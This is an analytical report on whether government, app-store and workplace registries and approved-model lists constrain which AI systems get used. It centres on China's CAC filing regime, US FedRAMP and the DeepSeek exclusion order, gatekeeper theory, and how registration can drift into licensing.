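# Do registries and approved-model lists constrain which AI systems get used?

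## What registries and approved lists are, and how to tell whether they constrain use

Governments, app stores and employers keep lists of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some only record which systems exist and who provides them. Others determine which systems a company may offer to the public, an agency may buy or an employee may use at work. Regulators have long kept similar lists of medicines and aircraft, and IT departments have kept lists of permitted software. Lists are attractive for AI because anyone can check whether a system is on one, while checking how it behaves takes expertise and time.

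A list can be official, current and long but have little effect on which AI systems people use, if most use happens where the list doesn't apply. A list that rarely excludes anything can still shape the market, because developers redesign their products to get onto it.

### Terms

A *registry* is an official record of AI systems or their providers. Entry may be a formality, as when a birth is registered, or a condition of operating, as when a car must be registered before it can lawfully use the road.

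An *allowlist* names what is permitted and excludes everything else by default, like an examination board's list of approved calculators. A *blocklist* permits everything except what it names, like the blocked numbers on a phone. The default often matters more than the entries, because an allowlist excludes a new product that nobody has examined, while a blocklist permits it until someone adds it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, therefore calls the allowlist the stronger of the two for restricting which programs run, in security guidance reproduced in Truyo's *CM.L2-3.4.8*. New AI products and versions arrive every month, so a blocklist of them is nearly always out of date.

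A *licence* is permission that an authority can withhold and that a system needs before it can lawfully be offered. A registry is a licence, whatever it is called, if officials can refuse to list a system and the refusal makes it unlawful to offer that system. This test applies to China's filing rules and to the US government's review of some of the most capable models before release.

A *gatekeeper* is an intermediary that can stop a system from reaching its users, such as an app store, a company that rents out computing power, or a purchasing office. Many gatekeepers apply rules that someone else wrote, as a pharmacist does when refusing to hand over a medicine without a prescription.

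An *open-weight model* is one that anyone can download and run on their own machine, because its developer has published its parameters, the numbers that training produces. The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes models this way. If DeepSeek closed, the copies people had already downloaded would still work.

### Four regimes

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, runs China's list, which has two tiers. A public-facing generative AI service that runs its own or an adapted model goes through *filing*, while a product that calls an already filed model goes through the lighter *application registration* with a local office. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had been filed and 955 applications registered, according to the CAC's latest two-monthly notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The list therefore records services and products, and the model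 behind each is a detail that the provider must display. The duty to file or register applies to providers of services that can sway public opinion or mobilise people, according to Digital Policy Alert's summary of the rules, *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*. Providers cannot lawfully offer such a service to the Chinese public unless it has completed one of the two procedures.

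Government purchasing lists apply to the buyer. In the United States, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) certifies the security of cloud services, including AI services. This certification covers the service in general, and FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026) also requires an official at each agency to accept the risk of that agency's own use. FedRAMP lists services rather than models, and the models inside a listed service can change. Kelley (2026), in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models reached agencies through ChatGPT Enterprise, which was already authorised. A service's absence from the list does not amount to a general ban, because some cloud services are ineligible for FedRAMP and some agency systems are outside its scope.

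The US government also keeps a blocklist alongside this allowlist. The FAR's *4.2303 FASCSA orders* (2026) forbids agencies from buying products, or buying from suppliers, named in a supply-chain exclusion order. An order against DeepSeek became public in October 2026 (Chen, *Homeland Security bans DeepSeek use in federal civilian agencies*, 2026). It names DeepSeek and its affiliates and also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's technology, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). The order doesn't apply to national security systems, and civilian agencies can ask for exceptions.

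Apple and Google decide which apps their stores carry, and they enforce those decisions at download. People who can't find an AI app in the store may still be able to use the same service through a web browser. The stores also enforce other parties' lists. TweakTown's *Apple applies Chinese licensing laws to the App Store* reported that in 2023 Apple began requiring proof of a Chinese state filing before it would publish a new app in its China store. More recently, Apple's *Communication Message* to a developer passed on a warning from China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology that it would demand the app's removal if the developer did not comply by 20 April 2026. That case concerned personal data, not AI, but a ministry could use the same channel to have an AI app removed.

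Workplace allowlists are the least visible of the four, because each employer keeps its own. They usually list applications. NIST's *application allowlisting* defines such a list as the applications and components authorised to be present or active on a machine, and *Guide to Application Whitelisting*, by Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, describes software that lets only those programs run. This software doesn't stop an employee from opening a chatbot's web page in an approved browser, so the employer must also filter the network or rely on a written policy. An unlisted chatbot may therefore be blocked or open normally. Employees' use of unapproved tools, often called shadow AI, can also move to personal phones, where neither control applies.

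### Constraint as a counterfactual

A list constrains use if people use unlisted systems less than they would without it. An *unlisted system* here means one that is missing from the relevant allowlist or registry, or named on a blocklist. Nobody observes how much people would have used these systems without the list, and most casual evidence fails to account for this.

FedRAMP's fast track for AI shows why it is hard to tell whether an approved list affects use. Under criteria published in August 2025, a chatbot service qualified only if at least five major agencies wanted it or the government's council of chief information officers recommended it (FedRAMP, 2025). ChatGPT Enterprise, the first service on the track, met both conditions. Heavy use of it after certification would therefore not prove that the list steered agencies towards it, because the demand came first. But certification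 may also have allowed agencies to act on that demand. Usage figures from before and after certification, for both certified and uncertified services, would help to show whether it did. FedRAMP lacks such figures even for products that it believes agencies use widely. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) quotes the programme's regret that it "lacks the necessary data" to demonstrate that use.

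The counterfactual becomes easier to handle in pieces. Take all the use of unlisted systems that people would attempt if no list existed, and follow it through the gate:

**share prevented = coverage × stopping rate × (1 − rerouting rate)**

*Coverage* is the share of attempts to use AI systems that pass through the gate where someone enforces the list. The *stopping rate* is the share of those attempts that the gate stops. The *rerouting rate* is the share of stopped attempts that reach the same unlisted system, or an equivalent one, by another route.

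Suppose employees try to use unapproved chatbots 1,000 times in a month. If coverage is 0.8, 800 attempts cross the company network and the other 200 happen on personal phones. If the network filter's stopping rate is 0.9, it stops 720 of the 800 and misses 80. If the rerouting rate is 0.3, 216 of the stopped attempts later succeed by another route. The list therefore prevents 504 of the 1,000 uses, a share of 0.8 × 0.9 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.504. The other 496 go ahead, fewer than a fifth of them because the filter missed them.

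Changing one number at a time shows where the result comes from. All the figures are invented.

| Case | Coverage | Stopping rate | Rerouting rate | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.504 |
| Perfect filter | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.560 |
| Lax filter | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.280 |
| Most attempts avoid the gate | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.063 |
| Most stopped users find another way | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.072 |

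Perfecting the filter adds less than six percentage points, while a fall in coverage to 0.1 removes almost the whole effect. At that coverage, even a filter that stops every attempt and allows no rerouting prevents only a tenth of the use. The share prevented can never exceed the smallest of the three factors (coverage, the stopping rate, and one minus the rerouting rate), because multiplying by the other two can only reduce it. Evidence that one factor is reliably low is therefore enough to show that a list prevents little, but showing that it prevents a lot requires evidence that all three are high.

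In the formula, people who never try an unlisted system because they expect the gate to stop them count as stopped, even though no log records them. People who switch to a listed system count as prevented use, because the list is meant to make them switch, although their total use of AI may not fall. A good listed alternative can therefore lower the rerouting rate even if the gate gets no stricter. GSA (2025), the agency that runs the US government's USAi platform, describes it as a shared place for agencies to try out AI models. USAi might have this effect, though its purpose was to speed adoption. The formula also needs a unit for attempts, because a count of people gives the same weight to someone who tries a banned chatbot once a month and someone who pastes documents into it all day.

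The factors also affect one another. A stricter gate gives people more reason to look for a detour, and those who have found one may skip the gate next time, which reduces coverage. In a system with several gates, one gate can also leave open a way around another. In 2023 China blocked the websites of Instagram, X and other Western services, but iPhone users there could still get the apps from Apple's store and run them through an unauthorised virtual private network (VPN), which routes a connection through a server abroad, as MacRumors' *Apple 'Concerned' About China's New App Store Rules Banning Unregistered Foreign Apps* (2023) described. The network block stopped ordinary visits, but the store did not apply the same list at that time and so supplied part of the detour. The clause on third-party products in the DeepSeek order is likewise an attempt to reduce rerouting, since an agency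 could otherwise buy the banned model under another company's name.

### Adaptation: when the list changes the product

The formula counts only the use that a list prevents, so its value is zero for a list that excludes nobody but changes what everybody gets. *Adaptation* is a change a developer makes to a product, model or supplier in order to be listed.

Apple's AI features in China are a clear case. Apple first released Apple Intelligence, its set of AI tools for phones and computers, in 2024, but not in China. In July 2026 the CAC registered seven on-device AI services for smartphones, including Apple's and Samsung's, according to MLex's *China clears Apple, Samsung on-device AI services for smartphone rollout* (2026). Cheng Yu's *Qwen-powered Apple AI to launch in China in December* (2026) reports that the version due on Chinese iPhones in December 2026 has Qwen, a family of models from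 the Chinese company Alibaba, built into the Siri assistant, the writing tools and the camera search. *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026) says that China's restrictions on foreign AI required Apple to work with Chinese partners, and that several features will be missing at launch.

An iPhone owner in Shanghai who asks Siri a question will then be using a listed service. Nothing will have been blocked, so a count of refusals will miss the effect of the rules, which limited whose model may answer and kept the product out of the country for about two years. How much of the change the list caused is again a counterfactual question, since Apple might have wanted a local partner anyway, for better Chinese-language quality or for commercial reasons. Regulation is the more convincing explanation because the delay was long and the same features were on sale elsewhere.

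Adaptation can also be slight. To qualify for FedRAMP's fast track, a service needed single sign-on, role-based access controls, and a guarantee that what a model learned from an agency's data would stay with that agency unless it agreed otherwise. A company can meet these requirements by changing the software around a model without changing the model itself. Researchers can measure adaptation by comparing the listed version with the one sold where no list applies and identifying which differences the list required.

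### What the evidence can measure

No single kind of evidence covers every part of the formula. Theory can indicate which factor is likely to be the weakest and how the factors affect each other, but not the size of these effects or of the factors themselves. Legal texts and interviews with the people who handle applications help assess coverage, by showing who falls under a rule, and adaptation, by showing what officials ask for. Outside audits, in which researchers check whether a store carries apps it should refuse, come closest to measuring a stopping rate. Natural experiments compare use before and after a sudden block and can detect rerouting. With a good comparison group, they can also estimate the product of all the factors. Case reports prove that a ban, a detour or a redesign happened, but they don't show how common it is.

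Surveys and network logs mostly measure the unapproved use that continues despite a list. Hale (2026) reported in *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* that half of workers use unapproved tools every month, and Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* that two-thirds of office workers admit to secretly using banned ones. These figures show that workplace lists don't stop all unapproved use. We can't tell from them whether lists prevent most of it or none, because they don't include what the same workers would have done without a list. Logs are more accurate than workers' memories about use on the company's network, but they miss use on employees' personal phones, which is the use that lowers coverage.

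Official records are the most plentiful evidence, but also the easiest to read too much into. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that China's list held 748 filed services at the end of 2025. The list grew by two-thirds over the next ten months, gaining 48 services in January and February 2026 and 133 in September and October. Tighter enforcement could explain the rise, but so could faster approvals or more companies with something to file. The count leaves out services that operate without filing and those that gave up, so nobody can use it to calculate what share of services have filed or what share the requirement stopped.

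A high number of removals has the same defect. It leaves out how many systems were submitted, and it counts an abandoned copycat app the same as one with a million users. The number can also rise because enforcement is failing, if developers keep submitting forbidden products hoping some will get through. If everyone expected the list to be enforced, hardly anyone would submit such products, and there would be almost no removals.

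## Theory: when a list should bind and when it should not

Whether developers and users take a list seriously depends largely on who enforces it, which is often not the government. A developer may care more about being refused by an app store or a purchasing office than about any fine. Legal scholars worked out when this kind of enforcement succeeds long before anyone listed AI models. Their theory and the objections to it suggest where a list should *bind*, meaning change what people offer or use.

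### Enforcement through intermediaries

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, examined laws that hold private parties liable when they could have disrupted someone else's misconduct by withholding their cooperation. For example, an accountant can stop a fraud by refusing to sign false accounts. The accountant usually gains little from the fraud and has a career to lose, so a threat that wouldn't deter the fraudster may deter the accountant.

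Kraakman set four conditions for using gatekeepers this way, which Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, later applied to the internet:

- The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties can't deter it.
- Gatekeepers don't already have enough reason of their own to stop it.
- Gatekeepers can and will stop it reliably, even if the wrongdoer would prefer to deal with someone else.
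- The law can induce gatekeepers to detect it at reasonable cost.

A list helps mainly with the last of these. Kraakman distinguished bouncers, who turn people away on simple grounds, from chaperones, who monitor a client through a long and close relationship. Judging whether a chatbot is dangerous requires a chaperone, but a bouncer can check for a filing number, so a list should raise the stopping rate.

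A list doesn't remove a wrongdoer's alternatives if only some distributors check it. If a hundred websites offer the same model and only ten check the list, users can go to the other ninety. A government can enforce a list much more easily when it needs the help of two app stores than when it needs the help of every website.

Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu made a related argument in their 2006 book *Who Controls the Internet?*, in response to people who expected the internet to become a borderless community. According to the summary in H2O's *Digital Platforms* (2019), a course reading list, they describe how governments pressed local intermediaries to restrict online content. For example, Yahoo had to restrict sales of Nazi memorabilia in France. It matters that the intermediaries are local because a court can fine a company with offices and bank accounts in the country, but has little hold over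 a volunteer abroad who runs a download site.

Gatekeepers must also be willing to check. Zittrain recounts a 1995 case in which a New York court held the online service Prodigy more responsible for its users' posts because Prodigy screened them. A rule like that rewards intermediaries for checking less. A duty to consult a list avoids this problem if the law protects gatekeepers that consult it.

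*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) argues that gatekeeper liability is justified only if adding it to direct liability deters wrongdoing more cheaply than the alternatives would, and that supporters can rarely prove this. Applied to AI, the objection is that a government could simply penalise the developer of a harmful system. That works when the government can reach the developer, so the case for a gatekeeper is strongest when the developer is abroad or anonymous and the gatekeeper is known and based in the country.

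Others worry about the harm gatekeeping can do when it works. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warns that the intermediaries who carry speech online are easy choke points for censorship. Rory Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers* finds promise in using large firms to inspect and punish their business partners, because regulators are short of resources, but warns that a badly designed scheme would give those firms authority without accountability. Both warnings are reasons to be careful about creating lists, but neither is a reason to expect lists to fail.

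### Registries as a source of information

A registry can also be useful without blocking any models. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023), in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, argued that governments knew only what AI companies chose to tell them and could not write sensible rules on that basis. They proposed that each country register models at or slightly above the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. Developers would confidentially describe a model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but not hand over the model. Deploying or using an unregistered model above the threshold would be unlawful.

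Hadfield and her co-authors expected most of those who complied to be harmless. They saw this as an advantage, because registration would reveal who was trying to avoid it. But investigators can notice a missing entry only if they already know that the model exists. The registry would therefore help those who had learned of the model from another source, such as a customer or a former employee.

Known companies may also leave incidents unreported, depending on how the law defines what they must report. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* describes how a European duty to report serious incidents depends on one definition. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared software, and the institute suggests this may be partly because the duty's scope is uncertain.

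*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, concerns *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They wanted regulators to get information through disclosure, audits and whistleblowers. They also considered licensing, a stronger tool, which they thought was warranted only for the highest-risk AI, where evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. They doubted that requiring a licence to release a model would be enough, because thieves can steal a model before its release and companies use models internally. A list that applies only at public release would cover neither case.

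The most detailed design is *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), from the research group Convergence Analysis. It proposed that developers register frontier models before deployment and confirm or update the entries twice a year. Hadfield was one of its four authors, so the report develops the 2023 idea rather than independently endorsing it. Developers who failed to comply would pay a percentage of their turnover, and customers would have to check that a model was registered, much as US employers must check that a new worker may legally work. McKernon and colleagues expected the customer check to work best between businesses, since prosecuting every member of the public who used an unregistered chatbot would be a poor use of resources. Gatekeeper theory supports the same conclusion, because a phone maker is easier to find than its customers and has more to lose.

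President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to notify the government of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. No model met that threshold when McKernon and colleagues published in September 2024, and the Trump administration repealed the order in January 2025. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, found that the US still had no registry specifically for AI, while China had established several.

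Interest in registration has since spread to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as making purchases with little supervision. Hadfield wants agents registered so that courts can find out who is responsible for them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes Werbach's tiered scheme, which would offer legal protections to deployers who register their agents. If the protections were valuable enough, deployers would register even if nobody turned away unregistered agents.

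### How registration turns into licensing

The registry proposed by McKernon and colleagues resembles a licensing scheme in that it would take effect before release, and customers could not lawfully use an unregistered model. The main difference is that officials would have to accept any complete and truthful entry. McKernon and colleagues insisted that the registry was neither a licensing scheme nor a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but if officials can delay acceptance, it can become a licensing scheme in practice without any change in the law.

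Suppose a developer may release a chatbot once the registry has accepted a form that asks only for facts. An official asks for more detail about the training data. The developer supplies it, and the official asks for test results, then suggests that the chatbot should decline certain questions. Nobody has refused the application, so the developer has no decision to appeal, but it still can't release the chatbot. It makes the change because waiting would cost more. The official has imposed a condition that isn't in the law, and the registry records an ordinary registration.

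Delay is an especially strong threat in AI because products become outdated so quickly. A three-month wait takes up half the selling life of a model that is replaced after six months, but little more than 1% of the selling life of a product that sells for twenty years. An approval procedure that barely affects most goods can therefore effectively block an AI model.

The law can limit officials' power to delay a launch by making registration take effect when the developer submits the form, or automatically after a fixed period unless officials object in writing. China's 2021 registry of algorithms, as McKernon and colleagues describe it, gave providers ten days after publication to report, so officials could not use it to delay a launch. Lawyers disagree about whether China's later filing procedure for generative AI is a licence.

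The power to remove an entry has a similar effect. *Frontier AI Regulation* gives the example of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which can revoke a company's registration and so effectively end public trading in its stock. Hadfield describes registering AI models as a possible "off-switch". A customer's software could check a model's status every time it called the model, and a suspension would then stop commercial use almost at once.

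The proposals have moved in this direction. In 2023, Hadfield and her co-authors presented de-registration as a penalty for inadequate or deceptive disclosure. Her 2026 version would also let officials suspend a model because of a serious risk, including one revealed by another developer's disclosures. McKernon and colleagues would make safety evaluations a condition of entry once good ones exist. These powers may be justified, but a developer could reasonably see the first, undemanding version of a registry as the start of a licensing system.

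### Why a list might fail, or bind the wrong people

The most direct objection is that users will go elsewhere. Zittrain writes that the file-sharing company Grokster lost in the US Supreme Court in 2005, but that the ruling had no practical effect on the distribution and use of such software. The newest networks often had no central service that a court could shut down. Downloadable AI models are similarly hard to control, because anyone with a copy can pass it on under another name.

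Developers can also move to less regulated countries. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) lists such moves by frontier developers among the risks of its own proposal, and suggests harmonised rules and a link to export controls as remedies. Hadfield's scheme partly addresses the problem, because customers would have to check registration wherever the developer was based. A company that moved abroad would still need to register to sell in the country it had left. This gives a large market considerable leverage over companies that want its revenue, but much less over developers who publish models for free. Companies may stay out of a small market rather than register.

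Another objection is that lists favour large companies. If getting listed cost $500,000 in legal work and testing, a company with annual revenue of $1 billion would spend 0.05% of it on listing, while one with $1 million would spend half. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* warns that licensing could consolidate the market among a few well-resourced companies, and adds that many of its concerns also apply to registration. McKernon and colleagues would limit the damage by asking for little information and covering only the most advanced models, which few companies can afford to build. That is a reasonable defence of a frontier registry, but not of a list that covers every public chatbot, which may bind newcomers tightly and have little effect on established companies.

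Reviewers also tend to approve what they can test, so a list can change products a great deal without making them safer. McKernon and colleagues acknowledge that existing evaluations can test for specific known dangers but can't show that a frontier model is safe, and that the public may take a pass as proof of safety. A forum post, *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, describes a fictional safety researcher who wants to investigate a new risk but is told by her manager to get a model through outdated official standards. The incentive is plausible, since the company needs the approval and nobody requires the other work. The Institute for Law & AI's *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* calls this kind of failure "governance misspecification," meaning that what a rule measures stops tracking the rule's purpose.

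A list of model names can go out of date even when no new product appears, because developers update models without renaming them. Hadfield notes that outsiders often can't tell whether a company has changed a model since its evaluation, or which model answered a particular request. The threshold for inclusion also goes out of date. In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, Sexton (2026) thinks training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) is a workable way to define the frontier for now, but that definitions will have to keep changing and focus on capabilities.

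McKernon and colleagues would group models into families and ask for details of only the most capable members, which saves paperwork but leaves officials relying on developers to report changes. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would apply frontier AI rules to large developers instead of particular models. A company's name changes less often than its products do, and the rules would cover a new model from its first day. But a blocklist of companies also excludes their harmless products, and it misses copies of their models run by others unless it covers those copies too, as the US order against DeepSeek tries to do.

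### Predictions

If these arguments are right, the evidence should show the following.

1. Lists bind most tightly on large firms with staff, assets or paying customers in the country that keeps the list. If small foreign developers comply about as often as large domestic ones, the theory of local intermediaries is wrong or incomplete.

2. After a sudden block, use of the blocked system falls and then partly recovers as people find other routes. The recovery is larger where those routes are cheap and the permitted alternatives are poor.

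3. A gate that checks names stops the named product much more often than it stops a renamed copy, or another company's product that uses the same model.

4. Where nobody may launch a system until officials accept its registration, formal refusals are rare. The effects appear instead as late launches and altered products, with most of the alterations in whatever the officials test. Frequent refusals, or products identical to those sold elsewhere, would count against this.

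5. Small companies increasingly build on models that are already listed and give up registering their own. Cheap access to good models would push them the same way without any list, so a fair test needs a comparison with a market that has none.

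## China's filing rules, as texts, lawyers and product histories describe them

China's system for generative AI grew out of a registry that companies entered after launching a product. Officials now test public-facing chatbots before launch, and began doing so without first writing the change into law. If registration has become licensing, there should be few formal refusals and many late or altered products.

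### From the algorithm registry to Article 17

The algorithm registry dates from rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022. These rules cover programs that personalise feeds, rank or filter results, generate content, or make dispatching decisions, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a survey of Chinese AI law from the firm Han Kun. Providers must register if their services have "public opinion properties" or could mobilise people, a phrase that recurs in the later rules. Under Article 24, they have ten working days after launch to submit their name, the type of service and algorithm, and a self-assessment.

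For *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (2022), Sheehan and Du read the registry's user manual to find out what the CAC was collecting. The public entries contained almost nothing. The social network Weibo, for example, said it ranked popular searches by adding their search, discussion and sharing popularity and multiplying the total by an interaction rate, which an outsider could more or less have guessed. In the confidential part, companies had to name each training dataset and its source, state whether the algorithm took in biometric or other personal information, and upload the self-assessment, but they did not have to hand over code. Sheehan and Du also cite a report that staff of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, resorted to metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to CAC officials.

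At that stage the registry did little more than collect information, although Sheehan and Du thought it gave the CAC a basis for demanding more. In January 2023, rules on "deep synthesis", meaning software that generates text, voices, images or virtual people, extended the same duties to companies that supply the technology to others. One model can therefore have two entries. Baidu registered its ERNIE model once for its consumer app and website and again for its business products, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by the pseudonymous Bit Wise in the newsletter ChinaTalk.

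The rules for chatbots came a few months later. A draft of April 2023 would have required providers to apply for a security assessment before offering generative AI to the public, according to the Library of Congress (2023). The Chinese central government issued the final version, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, that July. Article 17 applies only to services with public opinion properties or the capacity to mobilise people. Their providers must carry out a security assessment "in accordance with relevant state provisions" and register their algorithms under the 2022 rules. Read literally, this gives them ten working days after launch to register, as in the 2022 rules. Article 17 itself does not require providers to wait for officials to accept the assessment or registration.

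In practice, providers did have to wait. Bit Wise recounts that in the summer of 2023, officials fell back on a 2018 security assessment for new technologies, which also involved the police. Some lawyers called it "security assessment 2.0". After the final measures came out, a new procedure run by the CAC alone replaced it. One Chinese lawyer said of the sequence, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

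### How a service gets filed

The new procedure operates alongside the algorithm registry, so lawyers began calling the two a dual system. Application registration is a third procedure.

| Procedure | Who goes through it | What officials do |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm registration | Providers of recommendation, deep synthesis and generative services that could sway or mobilise the public | Collect forms and a self-assessment |
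| Filing | Public-facing generative AI services that run their own or an adapted model | Test the model before launch, sometimes in several rounds |
| Application registration | Products that call an already filed model | Record the product at a local office |

The sequence for a company with its own chatbot, as Bit Wise reconstructed it in 2024, runs roughly as follows.

1. The company registers its algorithm, which is largely a formality. Some products need nothing more.
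2. For a public-facing product, it then prepares a filing. The attachments include a security self-assessment, the service agreement, the rules for the workers who label training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
3. It creates test accounts, through which the provincial cyberspace office can question the model before launch.
4. If officials dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model, usually by training it further, and they test it again. This can go on until the CAC is satisfied.
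5. The provincial office announces the filing, and the CAC later adds it to a national notice.

Bit Wise's sources disagreed on several details. Some said companies start the process themselves, others that it always begins with a request from the CAC. Some said provincial offices run their own tests, others that they only forward documents to Beijing. Some lawyers had heard that the CAC outsources the testing, but Bit Wise could not establish to whom. Regulators also seem to stay in contact with companies after launch, much as they do with Chinese social media platforms.

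Application registration skips most of this. A product qualifies if it uses a filed model directly, for example through a programming interface, according to MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025). The lighter process makes sense if officials have already examined the underlying model. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, required anyone who built a service on a third party's foundation model to use a filed one.

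Together, these rules give small companies a strong reason to build on someone else's model. A start-up building a tutoring app can train or adapt its own model and submit it to repeated testing, or it can use one that has already passed and register locally. If it chooses the second option, it can only use suppliers on the list. The list can therefore determine which models thousands of products use, even if officials never examine most of those products closely.

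### Who falls outside

The Interim Measures apply to services that provide generated text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. They largely exclude a bank that runs a model only for its own staff, a university laboratory that trains a model without offering it to the public, and a Chinese company that sells its chatbot only abroad. They also cover a foreign company that wants to offer a service to the public in China.

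The boundary is least clear for products sold to businesses. Industry insiders told Bit Wise that officials read "public-facing" broadly and may include some products meant only for enterprise clients. Still, the hurdle for consumer products is much higher, and Bit Wise suggested that some companies might turn to business customers or launch overseas while they waited to launch in China. Those companies would be adapting to the list by changing their market, and might not change their product at all.

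These duties apply to people who offer services to the public. Someone who downloads an unfiled model and runs it at home is not offering such a service and so has nothing to file. The legal texts therefore show which providers must file, but people may be using services that never did.

### What the model has to pass

Developers know a good deal about the test because China publishes the standard for the self-assessment. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, says TC260's 2024 document set the standard for the security assessment in Article 17. Companies were to assess themselves against it and submit the report when they filed. Its successor, the national standard GB/T 45654-2025 (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025), took effect on 1 November 2025 and keeps the earlier document's 31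 risks and its limit on bad training data.

| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Risks to check for | 31 types |
| Training data | No source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", checked by sampling before and after collection |
| Answers | At least 90% of sampled answers free of all 31 risks |
| Refusals | Refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously seek illegal or unhealthy content, and answer all others |
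| Test questions | At least 2,000 |
| Blocked keywords | At least 10,000 |

The figures for test questions and keywords come from Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance website. The 31 risks fall into five categories, according to Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*. Some would be familiar in any country, such as biased output, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement. Others concern Chinese censorship, including how a model should answer questions about the country's political system and history.

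An overall pass rate of 90% is a weak guarantee against any particular kind of answer, including the kind officials care about most. A model could pass with listed risks in 100 of 1,000 sampled answers. If the questions were spread evenly over the 31 risks, each risk would account for about 3.2% of them, so a model could fail every question on three risks and stay within the 10% limit.

The standard is demanding in another respect. It applies the 90% threshold to the model's direct output, before any other processing, so a company can't use a keyword filter to raise a bad model's score. It has to train the model differently, which is a deeper change than the login and access controls that FedRAMP's fast track required. It also can't train the model to refuse everything, because the rule on refusals requires the model to answer any question that isn't obviously off limits. In the 2024 document,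 TC260 had a separate bank of questions to test for excessive refusals.

The "T" in GB/T means that the 2025 standard is recommended, not mandatory. The American editors who translated it doubt that officials can enforce its stricter parts, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete and how quickly they replace their models. But according to its text, the standard supports filing, testing and evaluation and can serve as a reference for regulators, so a company that wants a filing would be taking a risk by ignoring it. Some of the companies that must pass the test helped draft the standard, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek.

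There is no official account of what officials ask through the test accounts, though all the insiders who spoke to Bit Wise expected politically sensitive and otherwise forbidden content to come first. Companies grade themselves against the published thresholds, but these don't bind the official using the test account, who can keep asking for changes after a company has scored well over 90%.

### A registration or a licence?

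Two scholars of Chinese AI policy have described the system in nearly opposite terms, in passages that Bit Wise sets side by side. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that, according to lawyers, many AI firms now only have to register their security assessments with local CAC offices, rather than potentially needing a licence before launch. Matt Sheehan, who co-wrote the study of the registry's manual, wrote that regulators had come to treat registration "more like a licensing regime", because they withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety and security.

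If Zhang is right, the CAC knows which services exist but has little say in whether they reach the Chinese market, whereas if Sheehan is right, it can keep any chatbot out.

Bit Wise tried to settle the question using official documents, Chinese legal commentary and interviews with lawyers who had guided AI companies through the process. On model filing, the interviews support Sheehan's view. Officials get access before launch and can hold a product back. One lawyer added that it isn't really possible to fail, because a company that doesn't pass adjusts its model and tries again, though some may repeat this for a long time. The process therefore works almost exactly like a registry that delay has turned into a licensing system.

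The interviews are limited evidence. Bit Wise interviewed "several" unnamed lawyers between April and June 2024. People who advise applicants see the companies that hire advisers, and may miss those that passed easily on their own or gave up early. They also have some professional interest in describing the process as difficult. Sheehan commented on a draft of the article, so it isn't wholly independent of his side of the argument. Bit Wise also warns that the procedure kept changing, so much that one company's experience might not match another's three months later.

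A few well-placed witnesses are enough to support the claim that officials test models before launch, particularly when the witnesses disagree about so much else. But there are too few of them to establish how long a typical filing takes or how many companies abandon one.

The system may also have become less strict since then. One lawyer said in 2024 that the CAC was struggling with the number of filings and was considering fully checking only the riskiest models. That August, the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline the filing process and reduce its cost to companies. Earlier that year, Chinese officials had relaxed their review of data exports, partly because they couldn't keep up with applications.

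Standards, legal surveys and the experience of particular companies in 2025 and 2026 suggest that filing still works as permission for a company with its own model. In March 2026, for example, Apple described its AI features as waiting for the necessary clearances. The CAC published the filing that July in a notice, reproduced in 第一财经's *网信办发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息* (2026), that used the ordinary word for putting something on record. The Chinese business magazine Caixin called the same event regulatory approval in *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026).

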